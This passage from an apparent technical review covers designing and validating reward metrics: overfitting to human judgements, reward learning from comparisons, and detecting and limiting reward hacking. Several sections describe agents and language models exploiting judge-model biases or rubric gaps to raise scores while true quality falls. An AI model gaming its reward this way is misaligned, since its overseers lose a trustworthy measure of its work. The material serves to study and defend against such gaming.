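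Someone grading refund logs might accept every confident confirmation until they noticed a tool error just above one. If they became stricter after 20 logs, their early and late judgements would conflict, and no rubric could match both. The designer might then keep editing a rubric that was already right.

The designer can record when each judgement was made and which version of the rubric the grader had seen, and can later ask graders to judge a few early logs again. Differences caused by carelessness should go in both directions, whereas a change in standards will mostly shift the answers one way. After such a change, graders should regrade the affected logs before anyone uses them to test the metric.

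Changes in the agent can also make new criteria necessary. In the puzzle game, a criterion for coordinating subtasks appeared only after the agent had learned simpler skills. Zhu and colleagues add new criteria in each round but keep the old definitions fixed, which keeps scores comparable between rounds. Keeping an old definition would be a mistake, though, if people had changed their minds about that criterion, because the metric would still be based on a standard they no longer hold.

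### Comparing agents without a fitted score

A designer who only wants to know which of two agents is better may not need to fit a metric. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) proposes comparing the agents' logs directly, one task at a time. The preferences come from a fixed rule, not from human judges. Under this rule, the better agent is the one that made more progress or made it sooner.

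The aim is to reduce ties. When two agents both succeed or both fail, a success rate treats them as equal, and this happened in 75 per cent of the comparisons Diaz studied. He offers three rules that use more of the log. Suppose a refund task has three equally important stages, and two agents reach them at these steps:

| Agent | Identifies customer | Finds order | Issues refund |
|---|---|---|---|
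| X | Step 2 | Step 7 | Step 12 |
| Y | Step 5 | Step 8 | Step 10 |

*Lexicographic return* looks at the highest level of progress where the agents differ. Y issues the refund sooner, so Y wins. *Return-paired preference* compares the agents at every level:

Δ = Σ (R_k − R_{k−1}) × sign(g_Y(R_k) − g_X(R_k))

R_k is a level of progress between 0 and 1, and g(R_k) is the step at which an agent first reaches it. X takes 2, 5 and 5 steps on the three stages, and Y takes 5, 3 and 2. X finishes the first two stages earlier and the third later, so Δ = 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which favours X. *Interval-paired preference* instead compares the time spent on each stage. Y is faster at the last two, so it wins by 1/3.

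All three rules cut ties to about 35 per cent. Diaz also tested them on simulated agents that he made by adding increasing amounts of noise to an optimal policy, so he knew their true order. The rules ordered at least 94 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 13 per cent for success rate. When he compared runs from the same model as if they came from different models, none of the rules produced a significant difference, so the extra distinctions are unlikely to be noise.

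Comparing two agents by averaging the preferences over tasks requires no fitting. To rank many agents, however, Diaz fits a Bradley-Terry model, so the ranking depends on fitted scores.

The rules also depend on a record of progress that people would accept. An agent that cheats to pass a check is often fast, and these rules would give it further credit for speed. They also assume that progress never decreases, so they cannot penalise an agent that issues a refund and then charges the customer twice.

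Even the preference for speed needs checking. In one of Diaz's examples, one agent solves all five tasks, while another solves four of them one step faster and fails the fifth. The second agent wins four of the five comparisons. If failing the fifth task meant that a customer never received a refund, the shop would probably prefer the first agent. Before adopting one of these rules, a designer should ask people to judge cases like this.

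## Guarding the revised metric against overfitting

A revised metric can agree with every human judgement and still fail. With a collision weight of 5 and a brake weight of 1, the four-drive metric matched all six judgements, yet it would have rated a crash on five trips in six as acceptable. A metric may fit only the cases people judged, it may work only with one learning algorithm or one version of the task, or an agent trained on it may find behaviour that the metric overrates. Held-out judgements are good for detecting the first problem but usually don't reveal the other two, so a designer needs more than one test.

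### Fitting the judged cases

An overfitted metric has a high TAC on the pairs used to revise it and a much lower TAC on new ones. The risk of overfitting depends on how many weights the designer can adjust and how many pairs constrain them.

When a metric is a weighted sum, its verdict on a pair depends only on the differences between the two trajectories' attributes. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many different sets of answers a rule of this kind can reproduce. With N pairs, d free weights and no ties, the number is

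2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d − 1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The formula assumes that the attribute differences are in general position, which means that no d of them are linearly dependent. If they aren't, the number is smaller.

Participants in the Lunar Lander study tuned eight weights while looking at 15 pairs. Fifteen pairs have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sets of answers, and eight weights can reproduce 19,816 of them. If the expert had tossed a coin for every answer, there would have been a 60 per cent chance that some choice of weights matched all 15.

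| Pairs | Chance that eight weights can match random answers |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 15 | 60% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 30 | 0.4% |
| 148 | Less than 1 in 10³² |

The 60 per cent is an upper limit, because many Lunar Lander pairs probably don't differ in crashes or safe landings, which breaks the assumption. Even so, a perfect match on 15 pairs is weak evidence, while a perfect match on all 148 of the expert's pairs could not be luck.

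Pairs taken from a ranking constrain the weights much less than the same number of unrelated pairs. Nine ranked trajectories make 36 pairs. If 36 unrelated pairs were answered at random, the chance that some choice of eight weights would match every answer is about 1 in 4,000. But eight weights can reproduce any ranking of nine trajectories, even a random one, if the trajectories' attributes are in general position. A designer should therefore count trajectories as well as pairs.

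No trajectory in a held-out pair should appear in any pair used to revise the metric. Suppose the designer revises the metric on "A beats B" and "B beats C" and holds out the pair A and C. Any metric that matches the first two judgements must score A above C, so the held-out pair can't show whether the revised metric is overfitted.

Trajectories from one policy also tend to resemble each other. If a car always brakes late, a metric can overfit to that car and will still pass a test on more of its drives. The designer should hold out every trajectory from at least one policy, preferably one trained on a different reward. For language-model agents, the designer should also hold out whole tasks, because Ryan and colleagues warn that a metric built from 25 tasks can pick up the peculiarities of those tasks.

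The held-out set also becomes less reliable the more often a designer uses it to choose between metrics. Suppose a designer has 20 held-out pairs and tries a worthless metric that agrees with people half the time. The metric has a 2 per cent chance of getting at least 15 pairs right. If the designer tries 50 such metrics, and their errors are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one gets 15 or more. Fifty tries is realistic, since several Lunar Lander participants adjusted their weights more often than that. This can happen even if the designer never looks at the individual answers and only picks the version with the best held-out score.

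A simple precaution is to split the judgements into three parts. The designer revises the metric on the first, chooses between versions on the second, and looks at the third only once, to test the chosen version. If that version fails, the designer can use the third part for further revision, but the next version needs new judgements for its final test.

Small final tests are imprecise. If a metric agrees with people on 30 of 40 unrelated pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its agreement rate runs from about 62 to 88 per cent. A test of this size is enough to reject a bad metric but usually too small to choose between two decent ones.

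If the metric fails on held-out pairs, adding weights will probably make it worse. The designer can instead collect more judgements, or constrain the weights by dropping attributes, fixing signs (no metric should reward a crash) and setting a weight from an indifference point.

### Fitting the training setup

A designer who repeatedly adjusts a reward function and retrains the agent may overfit the function to a particular algorithm. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied how often this happens. It used the Hungry-Thirsty task, in which an episode lasts 200 steps and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

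The researchers trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' cumulative task score (steps without hunger) during training. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again. They also compared four algorithms on a set of 107 functions.

| What changed | Rank correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.04 to 0.12 |
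| Learning rate | 0.11 |
| Algorithm | −0.08 to 0.25 |

A reward function that did well in one setup was therefore hardly more likely than any other to do well in another. For example, agents trained on one function spent about 28 steps per episode without hunger when they used an algorithm called DDQN, but only about three when they used A2C. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because each ranking used only ten agents per function. But when Booth and colleagues retrained the most extreme cases, up to 1,000 times each, the differences remained. The score also covers all of training, so a function ranks low if agents learn slowly from it, even if they end up behaving well.

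The researchers then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Twenty-two of them tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in at least the easier layouts. The researchers counted 15 of these 22 (68 per cent) as having overfitted, because each had tried and rejected a function that beat their final choice by a clear margin with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant rejected a function that gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode with DDQN and submitted one that gave 0.2.

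The 68 per cent figure calls for some caution. Booth and colleagues tested the functions only with standard settings, and didn't check whether each final choice was better with the participant's own algorithm. Some participants may simply have chosen badly. A rejected function also had three chances to beat the final choice, one with each algorithm.

The other main result doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. The researchers calculated the best policy under each submitted function and checked whether any other policy could do better on the task. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 functions passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53 per cent of participants had written a reward function for the wrong task.

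Booth and colleagues attribute many of these failures to a habit of scoring states one at a time. About 83 per cent of participants reasoned roughly that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and should get the highest number, being both is worst and should get the lowest, and the other two states go in between. One participant gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking collects those points at nearly every step, up to 60 points in an episode. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that goes to eat will probably be thirsty before it gets there and will then lose a point at every step until it has walked back to the water, so the best policy under this function is to drink forever and never eat.

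Scoring whole trajectories would have exposed this flaw immediately, because anyone would rank a trajectory in which the agent eats above 200 steps of drinking. But of the 24 practitioners the researchers surveyed, 22 had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function, and only two had scored example trajectories.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once to help a particular algorithm learn it. Knox similarly advises keeping hints in a separate function, so that slow learning is never a reason to change the task reward.

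To tell whether the metric or the algorithm needs changing, the designer can use the task reward to score a trajectory from the disappointing agent and a better one, such as a human demonstration. If the better trajectory scores higher, the metric ranks the pair correctly and the algorithm has failed to find good behaviour. If the agent's trajectory scores higher, the metric is wrong.

### Behaviour that nobody judged

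A metric can pass both tests and still fail once an agent trains on it. Suppose it badly overrates one kind of behaviour, which appears in one trajectory in 1,000. A test on 40 held-out pairs contains 80 trajectories, so it has about an 8 per cent chance of including an example. But an agent that searches for high scores will look for exactly this behaviour, and after training it may appear in every trajectory. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same process for judge models by splitting the score into three parts:

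judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

An agent can raise its score by improving its work or by exploiting a bias in the metric, such as higher scores for longer answers. Reward hacking occurs when the part of the score that comes from the bias keeps growing while true quality stays level or falls.

*RubricArmor* (2026) recounts that Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models in 2023. They found that optimising a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowered the score from a separate "gold" model that stood in for the ground truth. This is called *overoptimisation*. Researchers have recently found it with rubrics too, even though a rubric's criteria are explicit.

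In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions. A judge model marked each answer against a rubric written for that question, and the marks served as the reward. A panel of three stronger models marked the same answers with the same rubrics, but the small model never trained on the panel's marks. The researchers ran the experiment with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

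With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. This share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With the stronger judge it didn't rise, but it was still between 15 and 28 per cent, so a better judge greatly reduces the problem without eliminating it.

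The panel is also an imperfect measure, though it agreed with human graders about as well as they agreed with each other. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, were similar. The agent trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, while the agent trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. The most common, at 33 per cent of cases, was to mark a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one of its two requirements. A refund criterion such as "checked identity and confirmed the refund" can lead to this error, so a designer could split it in two. In another 21 per cent of cases, the judges accepted an answer that mentioned the right topic without making the required point.

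Even a perfect judge can't penalise a flaw that the rubric leaves out. After training with the stronger judge, models that marked answers against the rubric preferred the trained agent, while models that judged overall quality without a rubric preferred the untrained one. The trained agent's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger split. Training raised the agent's coverage score by 5 points but lowered its appropriateness score by 28, to less than half its starting value. The damage showed up only on criteria held out from training. When given no rubric, judges from one model family preferred the untrained agent in about two-thirds of pairs, and judges from another preferred it in nearly all pairs. A judge from the same family as the training judge found less damage, so a designer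 should check results with a judge from a different family. These experiments used written answers and mostly automatic judges, so the size of the effect may differ for agents that use tools and for human judges.

### Collecting fresh judgements

The most direct remedy is to show people what the newly trained agent does and add their judgements to the data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current agent answered 1,000 instructions twice, a simulated judge picked the better answer to each, and the researchers fitted a new reward model and trained an agent on it.

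In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the agent had moved far enough from where it started. By the fourth round, the agents that restarted from the original policy each time stayed above zero even at that distance. Pooling the judgements from every round worked best, partly because it gave the reward model four times as much data. Using only the latest 1,000 judgements also did much better than the first round, so fresh judgements helped even without extra data.

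Restarting the agent each round was the most reliable choice. Agents that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover once they had learned to exploit an earlier reward model. Most of the gains came within three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. The experiments used very small language models and a larger reward model in place of a human judge, so three rounds may not be enough for another task.

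The new judgements should include comparisons with behaviour known to be acceptable. If people see only two versions of the new agent, and both block the on-ramp, their answers won't show that blocking it is bad. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' repair method pairs the new agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy in each round. It also penalises changes to the rewards in trajectories that the original metric already ranked correctly.

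### Keeping the agent near familiar behaviour

Fresh judgements find the damage after training. A *divergence penalty* tries to prevent it by charging the agent for moving away from a reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend training the agent to maximise

J(π) − λ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref)

Here J(π) is the agent's average return on the proxy, and μ_π and μ_ref show how often the agent and the reference policy visit each state and take each action there. The χ² divergence measures how different these frequencies are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

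Suppose ordinary drivers spend 1 per cent of their time stopped on the ramp, and only the split between stopped and not stopped matters. A policy that raises this to 2 per cent has √χ² ≈ 0.1, a negligible penalty, while one that spends half its time stopped has √χ² ≈ 4.9. The agent can therefore make small improvements with little penalty, but is penalised heavily for blocking the ramp.

Developers of language models usually penalise differences in actions rather than in the states visited, because differences in actions are easier to calculate. This can fail in long tasks. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, one policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. Each action looked similar to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states visited would catch that drift.

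The table shows the true reward in three of the simulators that Laidlaw and colleagues used. Each row has its own scale, and values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions (KL) | Penalty on states and actions (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
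| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy without a penalty failed badly in all three tasks. Both penalties prevented this, but only training with the penalty on states and actions clearly improved on the reference policy in every task. In the pandemic task, the improvement was small compared with what was possible, because the penalty kept the trained policy close to a mediocre reference policy.

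These figures make the method look better than it would in practice, because the researchers picked the best λ by looking at the true reward. A designer without a true reward would have to compare several values of λ using human judgements. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that agents trained this way still visited some states that the reference policy never reached. The neural network that estimates how far the agent has moved from the reference policy had received too little training to detect those states. Training it for longer reduced such visits.

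Liu and colleagues propose training the agent against the worst reward function that still correlates with the proxy to a chosen degree. In their tests, this improved the worst-case return compared with Laidlaw's method. The method can make an agent too cautious, and nobody knows the right correlation to assume. When the reward is a weighted sum of attributes, the method also shows which weights would reduce the agent's return most, so the designer can ask people about those attributes next.

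### Using several metrics at once

Another safeguard is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that are fitted separately and whose scores are averaged. The models give similar scores where there is plenty of data, and their errors may partly cancel where there is none. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this in a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. A single learned reward function sometimes gave high scores to places in the outer room that the data barely covered, and new agents went there. With the average of five functions, every new agent did at least as well as the agent that had helped to collect the data.

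The evidence from language models is less impressive. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the small reward models from successive rounds was not significantly better than using the latest one, although ensembles of larger reward models did better. In Liu and colleagues' language-model test, an ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy. Averaging can't correct an error that all the models share. If none of them measures braking, they will all score a jerky drive as highly as a smooth one.

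### Stopping early

If true quality rises and then falls during training, the designer would like to stop at the peak but can't locate it from the training score. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training score was highest at or very near the last checkpoint.

A second judge can help detect overfitting. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes scoring the agent's answers every 20 training steps on a kind of task it hasn't trained on, using both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. The direction of the two scores is more informative than the gap between them. A training judge that is always two points too generous creates a constant gap, but it can't make one score rise while the other falls, so training should stop when the scores move in opposite directions.

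Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no second judge. They had the agent write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how probable it considered those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

A gap near zero means that the agent already answers much as it would if it were given the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. Four runs is a small sample, though, and the gap probably can't be used to detect whether the rubric is missing something.

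When training a robot or a car, the designer can save copies of the agent and ask people to compare each copy with the one before. The designer can then keep the last copy that people clearly prefer to its predecessor. Stopping early protects that agent but doesn't repair the metric, so the next agent trained on it may reach the same exploit sooner.

### Training a new agent from scratch

An agent trained through several revisions of a metric is poor evidence that the final version works, because its good behaviour may come from training on an earlier version. McKinney and colleagues therefore freeze the finished reward function and train a new, randomly initialised agent on it.

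One experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. One agent produced the behaviour for comparison while the reward function was being learned. The reward function was then frozen and used to train new agents. When the first agent had more training between rounds of comparisons, it ran better, but the new agents ran worse. This is probably because a skilled agent mostly produces skilled behaviour, so the comparisons contained few clumsy movements. New agents start out clumsy, and the reward function had little basis for ranking their clumsy movements.

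The same trend didn't appear in the researchers' simpler grid tasks, and all the preferences were simulated. A hand-written metric with three weights is also less likely than a neural network to give strange scores in unfamiliar states. But retraining is a sensible test for any metric that others will reuse, and it is a good reason to keep judgements of bad trajectories after the agent has improved.

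A metric that works at one training length may fail at ten times that length. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, repaired rewards worked well for new agents, but in the glucose task the agents got worse when they trained for much longer.

### An acceptance procedure

No published standard defines when a revised metric is good enough. The checks below start with those that need the fewest resources, so that a bad metric fails before anybody trains an agent on it. The designer should set aside the judgements for the final test and write down the passing marks before starting the revision.

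1. Score the short list of pairs that the metric must rank correctly, such as the crash and the parked car, and calculate its indifference points. One wrong pair, or a level of risk that people reject, sends the metric back for new weights or attributes.
2. Compare TAC on the revision pairs with TAC on the pairs used to choose between versions. A large drop means that the metric has too many free weights or too few judgements. Check episode length alone as well, in case it explains the agreement.
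3. Freeze the metric and open the final test set once. The metric goes back if it does no better than the original proxy, and the next version needs a new test set.
4. Train new agents from random starts, using at least two algorithms and the hardest versions of the task as well as the easy ones. If an agent does badly and the metric correctly scores it below a better trajectory, change the hints or the algorithm and leave the metric alone.
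5. Have people compare the new agents' trajectories with those of the reference policy. Include the highest-scoring trajectories, where exploits are most likely, and don't show people the scores. If people prefer the reference policy in pairs where the metric prefers the new agent, add those pairs to the revision set and return to the diagnosis.
6. Continue training past the planned budget and repeat the comparison. If people's opinion falls while the score rises, the metric goes back. If there is no time to repair it, the designer can use it with a divergence penalty and a fixed stopping point, and should record both as conditions of its use.

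For the fifth step, 20 comparisons are a reasonable minimum. If people had no real preference, the new agent would win 15 or more of them only 2 per cent of the time. A rare disaster still matters even if the new agent wins a clear majority. For example, if it wins 19 comparisons but runs somebody over in the twentieth, the designer should add that trajectory to the list in the first step and start again.

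A metric that passes is approved only for the task, range of algorithms and amount of training used in the test. If a later agent is larger or trains for longer, the designer should return the metric to the fourth step, because that agent could reach behaviour that the tested agents didn't. A new judge model changes the metric itself, so the designer should start again from the first step, with fresh judgements for the final test.

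## Revising a metric or learning a reward from comparisons alone

All the repairs so far start from a hand-written metric. Reward learning from comparisons instead fits a neural network that assigns a reward to each step of a trajectory.

### The procedure

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the version that most later methods follow. Three processes run side by side:

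1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to collect as much of the network's reward as possible.
2. The system picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or says that they can't compare them.
3. Another algorithm adjusts the reward network to fit all the judgements so far.

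The third process uses the Bradley-Terry formula and *cross-entropy*, the same loss as in the delivery-van study. The loss is 0.31 if the formula gives the person's choice a probability of 73 per cent, and 1.31 if it gives 27 per cent.

In 2012, Akrour and colleagues had people compare whole trajectories, but on small problems where they could assume that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues replaced the features with deep networks and tried the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, without giving the agents the true reward. Most of the judges were contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds per pair. In the robot tasks, about 700 judgements were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 human judgements, and the results were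 mixed. In Q*bert, for example, the agent never got past the first level.

Researchers have to keep collecting judgements while the agent learns. When they collected them only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

Later methods have mostly kept this core. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for them, uses the same formula and loss, and warns that the learned reward may be poor if people make kinds of mistakes that the formula doesn't include. Most of the newer work tries to reduce the number of judgements needed. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025) lists several ways to do this, such as adding demonstrations, letting the agent explore before anybody judges it, and reusing data from earlier tasks.

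Muslimani and Taylor's own method uses the fact that bad behaviour is easy to produce. An agent acts at random for 50,000 steps, the designer labels every step with the lowest possible reward, and the network trains on those labels before anyone makes comparisons. With simulated judgements, this significantly improved performance in 23 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and significantly reduced it in none. They also ran a study with 16 people, and argue that such studies are essential because simulated and human judgements can lead to different results.

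### Learning acrobatic flight

Acrobatic flying looks like a good case for learning from comparisons, since people can recognise a graceful loop more easily than they can define one. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a small drone to fly continuous vertical loops. They also wrote by hand a reward for the task that increased with speed around a target circle and penalised drifting out of the circle's plane and abrupt motor commands.

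Their method fits five reward networks and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

Here m is the average return that the networks predict for a trajectory, s measures how much their predictions vary, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average returns differ by 1 and both values of s are 0.5, the probability is 92 per cent. If both are 2, it falls to 64 per cent. The agent also receives a bonus for visiting states where the networks' predictions differ widely, which produces informative clips for the next comparisons.

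The researchers first used the hand-written reward to generate 1,000 simulated judgements, then scored the resulting agents on that same reward.

| Training method | Average score | Share of hand-written reward's score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 432 | 100% |
| New method, 1,000 simulated judgements | 382 | 88.4% |
| Standard method, 1,000 simulated judgements | 239 | 55.2% |

These scores measure how well each method recovers a reward that somebody had already written, so they can't show that a learned reward is better than a written one. They are also very noisy, with each average taken from three runs and standard deviations between 81 and 191.

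Next, the person who had written the reward by hand judged 1,000 pairs. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Excluding 76 ties, the hand-written reward matched this person's judgements on 561 pairs and differed on 363, which is 60.7 per cent agreement and a TAC of about 0.21.

Merk and colleagues conclude that hand-written rewards can't capture what observers value, such as smoothness and timing. That probably explains part of the disagreement between the reward and the observers, but the clips lasted only 1.25 seconds, and people judging such short segments also seem to consider where the behaviour is leading, as the regret model assumes. The hand-written reward also penalised abrupt commands, which viewers can't see directly. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the test rather than the reward.

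Agents from all four setups, including the one trained on human judgements and the standard method, flew their loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training, so the real flights didn't distinguish between the setups. The more persuasive result is a vertical figure of eight, which the drone learned from human judgements without any hand-written reward.

### Turning the agreement score into a loss

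Comparisons can also train a written metric. Muslimani and colleagues wanted an algorithm to maximise TAC directly, so their smooth version, Soft-TAC, replaces its jumps with a curve:

Soft-TAC = average over pairs of y × tanh(α(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)))

loss = 1 − Soft-TAC

The label y is 1 if the person prefers τ₁ and −1 if they prefer τ₂. The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α controls how steeply. As α grows without limit, each correctly ordered pair contributes 1 and each misordered pair −1, which gives TAC when the data has no ties.

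Soft-TAC and cross-entropy differ most on pairs that the metric gets badly wrong. In the table, α = 1, the margin is the preferred trajectory's return minus the other's, and the pull is how strongly a pair drives the algorithm to increase that margin.

| Margin | Cross-entropy loss | Cross-entropy pull | Soft-TAC loss | Soft-TAC pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
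| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 1.76 | 0.42 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 0.01 |
| −10 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Suppose a judge clicks the wrong button, and the metric correctly scores the other trajectory 10 points higher. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the score difference is about as large as it can be for any pair, so the algorithm distorts the metric to fit the mistake. Soft-TAC limits the loss to 2, and its gradient for this pair is practically zero.

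However, the loss doesn't distinguish a wrong label from a wrong metric. The original four-drive metric scores the crash 3 points above the parked car. If fitting started from that metric, Soft-TAC would treat the most important judgement in the set almost as if it were a labelling mistake. Starting from small weights or using a smaller α avoids this. A designer should also list the misordered pairs after fitting, because a loss that ignores pairs that are hard to fit can hide a missing attribute.

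Soft-TAC limits the damage from wrong labels, and so does an older method from Christiano and colleagues. They assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, so no answer ever has a probability below 5 per cent and the loss on a pair can't exceed about 3. Muslimani and colleagues compared Soft-TAC with plain cross-entropy, so it's unclear whether Soft-TAC would also beat this older method.

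### What the theorems assume

The first theorem states that, when the labels contain no errors, a reward function minimises the Soft-TAC loss if and only if it ranks every pair as the person did. The second is the guarantee about noisy judgements described earlier, which holds even if the error rate varies from pair to pair.

Both theorems assume that some reward function of the chosen kind can match all the correct labels. The original four-drive metric fails this condition on the smooth and jerky drives. The second theorem also requires the chance of a wrong label to be below one half for every pair. It describes the average over all possible pairs, which a small sample may not reflect. Both theorems hold only as α goes to infinity, so they don't strictly cover the experiments, which used α = 1.

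### Results against cross-entropy

Muslimani and colleagues compared the two losses in four environments. Reacher is a simulated arm that must touch a target, and Hopper is a one-legged robot that must hop forward. The last column shows results for agents trained on each environment's default reward. Higher numbers are better, except for lap times.

| Task | Fitted part | Source of labels | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default reward |
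|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landing rate | 8 weights | One person, 148 pairs | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reacher, return | Whole network | Ratings by 7 people | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, return | Whole network | Ratings by 6 people | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo, lap time in seconds | 1 weight | Automatic, 1,429 pairs | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

Only the difference in Gran Turismo, the racing game, is statistically significant. There the labels came from lap times, so they contained no human misjudgements. But the algorithm could change only the weight for progress along the track, and some pairs didn't fit it. Under cross-entropy, those pairs offset the others and the weight stopped at 0.5. Soft-TAC gave them little influence and raised the weight to 7.0, compared with 1.0 in the default reward. Since all the other weights were fixed, a higher progress weight gave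 the agent more incentive to drive fast.

The researchers also had experts watch races and rank them from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 pairs. Rewards fitted to these rankings with Soft-TAC produced clearly different driving styles. For aggressive driving, rewards fitted with Soft-TAC led to significantly more off-track incidents than those fitted with cross-entropy. The differences between the losses for timid driving were not significant.

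In Reacher and Hopper, neither loss produced a reward that worked nearly as well as the default, although each person's ratings yielded thousands of pairs. Those pairs came from only about 160 rated trajectories per person in Reacher and 120 in Hopper, and nobody judged the new agents as they learned. Christiano and colleagues' results suggest that collecting judgements during training matters more here than the choice of loss.

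Soft-TAC can be used both to revise a metric and to learn a reward from scratch. In Gran Turismo, it adjusted one or two weights of a written metric and kept the rest fixed. In Hopper, the same loss trained a whole network with no task knowledge built in. The loss needs only the difference between two returns, so it could also fit a correction term, a learned function that the designer adds to the proxy.

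### How the two approaches compare

Revising a metric should take fewer judgements than learning a reward from scratch, because the designer's metric already ranks many pairs correctly. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Residual Reward Models* by adding a learned correction to three kinds of starting reward: a simple hand-written one, code from GPT-5, and a reward inferred from demonstrations. All three versions beat PEBBLE, a standard method that learns from scratch, on eight simulated robot tasks, with a scripted teacher supplying the judgements. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' repair method also needed fewer judgements than learning from scratch, again with simulated labels. Most of ICPL's advantage over PrefPPO came from the functions GPT-4 wrote.

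Human labels may be less efficient than these simulations suggest. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, a human label was typically between half as useful and just as useful as a simulated one. Both approaches would therefore need more labels, though the increase would not necessarily be proportionally the same.

Revising a metric depends on the starting metric, but the evidence on how much is mixed. Cao and colleagues report that their method works even when the meaning of the starting reward is reversed. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried revising proxies that cause reward hacking, such as the mean-speed reward for merging traffic, and found that the proxy alone guided exploration too poorly, even after many simulated judgements. They needed a reference policy to show the judge better behaviour.

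Cao and colleagues' method also limits how much it can correct the starting reward. It scales that reward to a standard deviation of 1 and allows a correction of at most 1 per step, so it can't cancel the error if the starting reward overrates a step by three standard deviations.

Learning from comparisons has a clear advantage when nobody can write down what they want, and the evidence comes from experiments with human judges. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 of their own judgements, in less than an hour. In another task, contractors were told to prefer a four-legged robot that stood upright, and their judgements worked better than simulated ones based on the true reward. The drone's figure of eight is a similar case.

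But judges' comparisons can only convey preferences about what the judges can see. Many robot tasks penalise large forces, and Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties because a person watching a clip can't see the forces. If a designer cares about energy use or wear on the motors, a written term is the simplest way to account for them.

A weighted sum is easier to inspect than a network. In the aggressive-driving experiment, which used human rankings, both losses reduced the collision penalty almost to zero. Anyone who reads the weights can see this and restore the penalty before training an agent. In a network, the same fault would be spread over thousands of numbers. A readable metric still needs testing, as the Hungry-Thirsty study showed.

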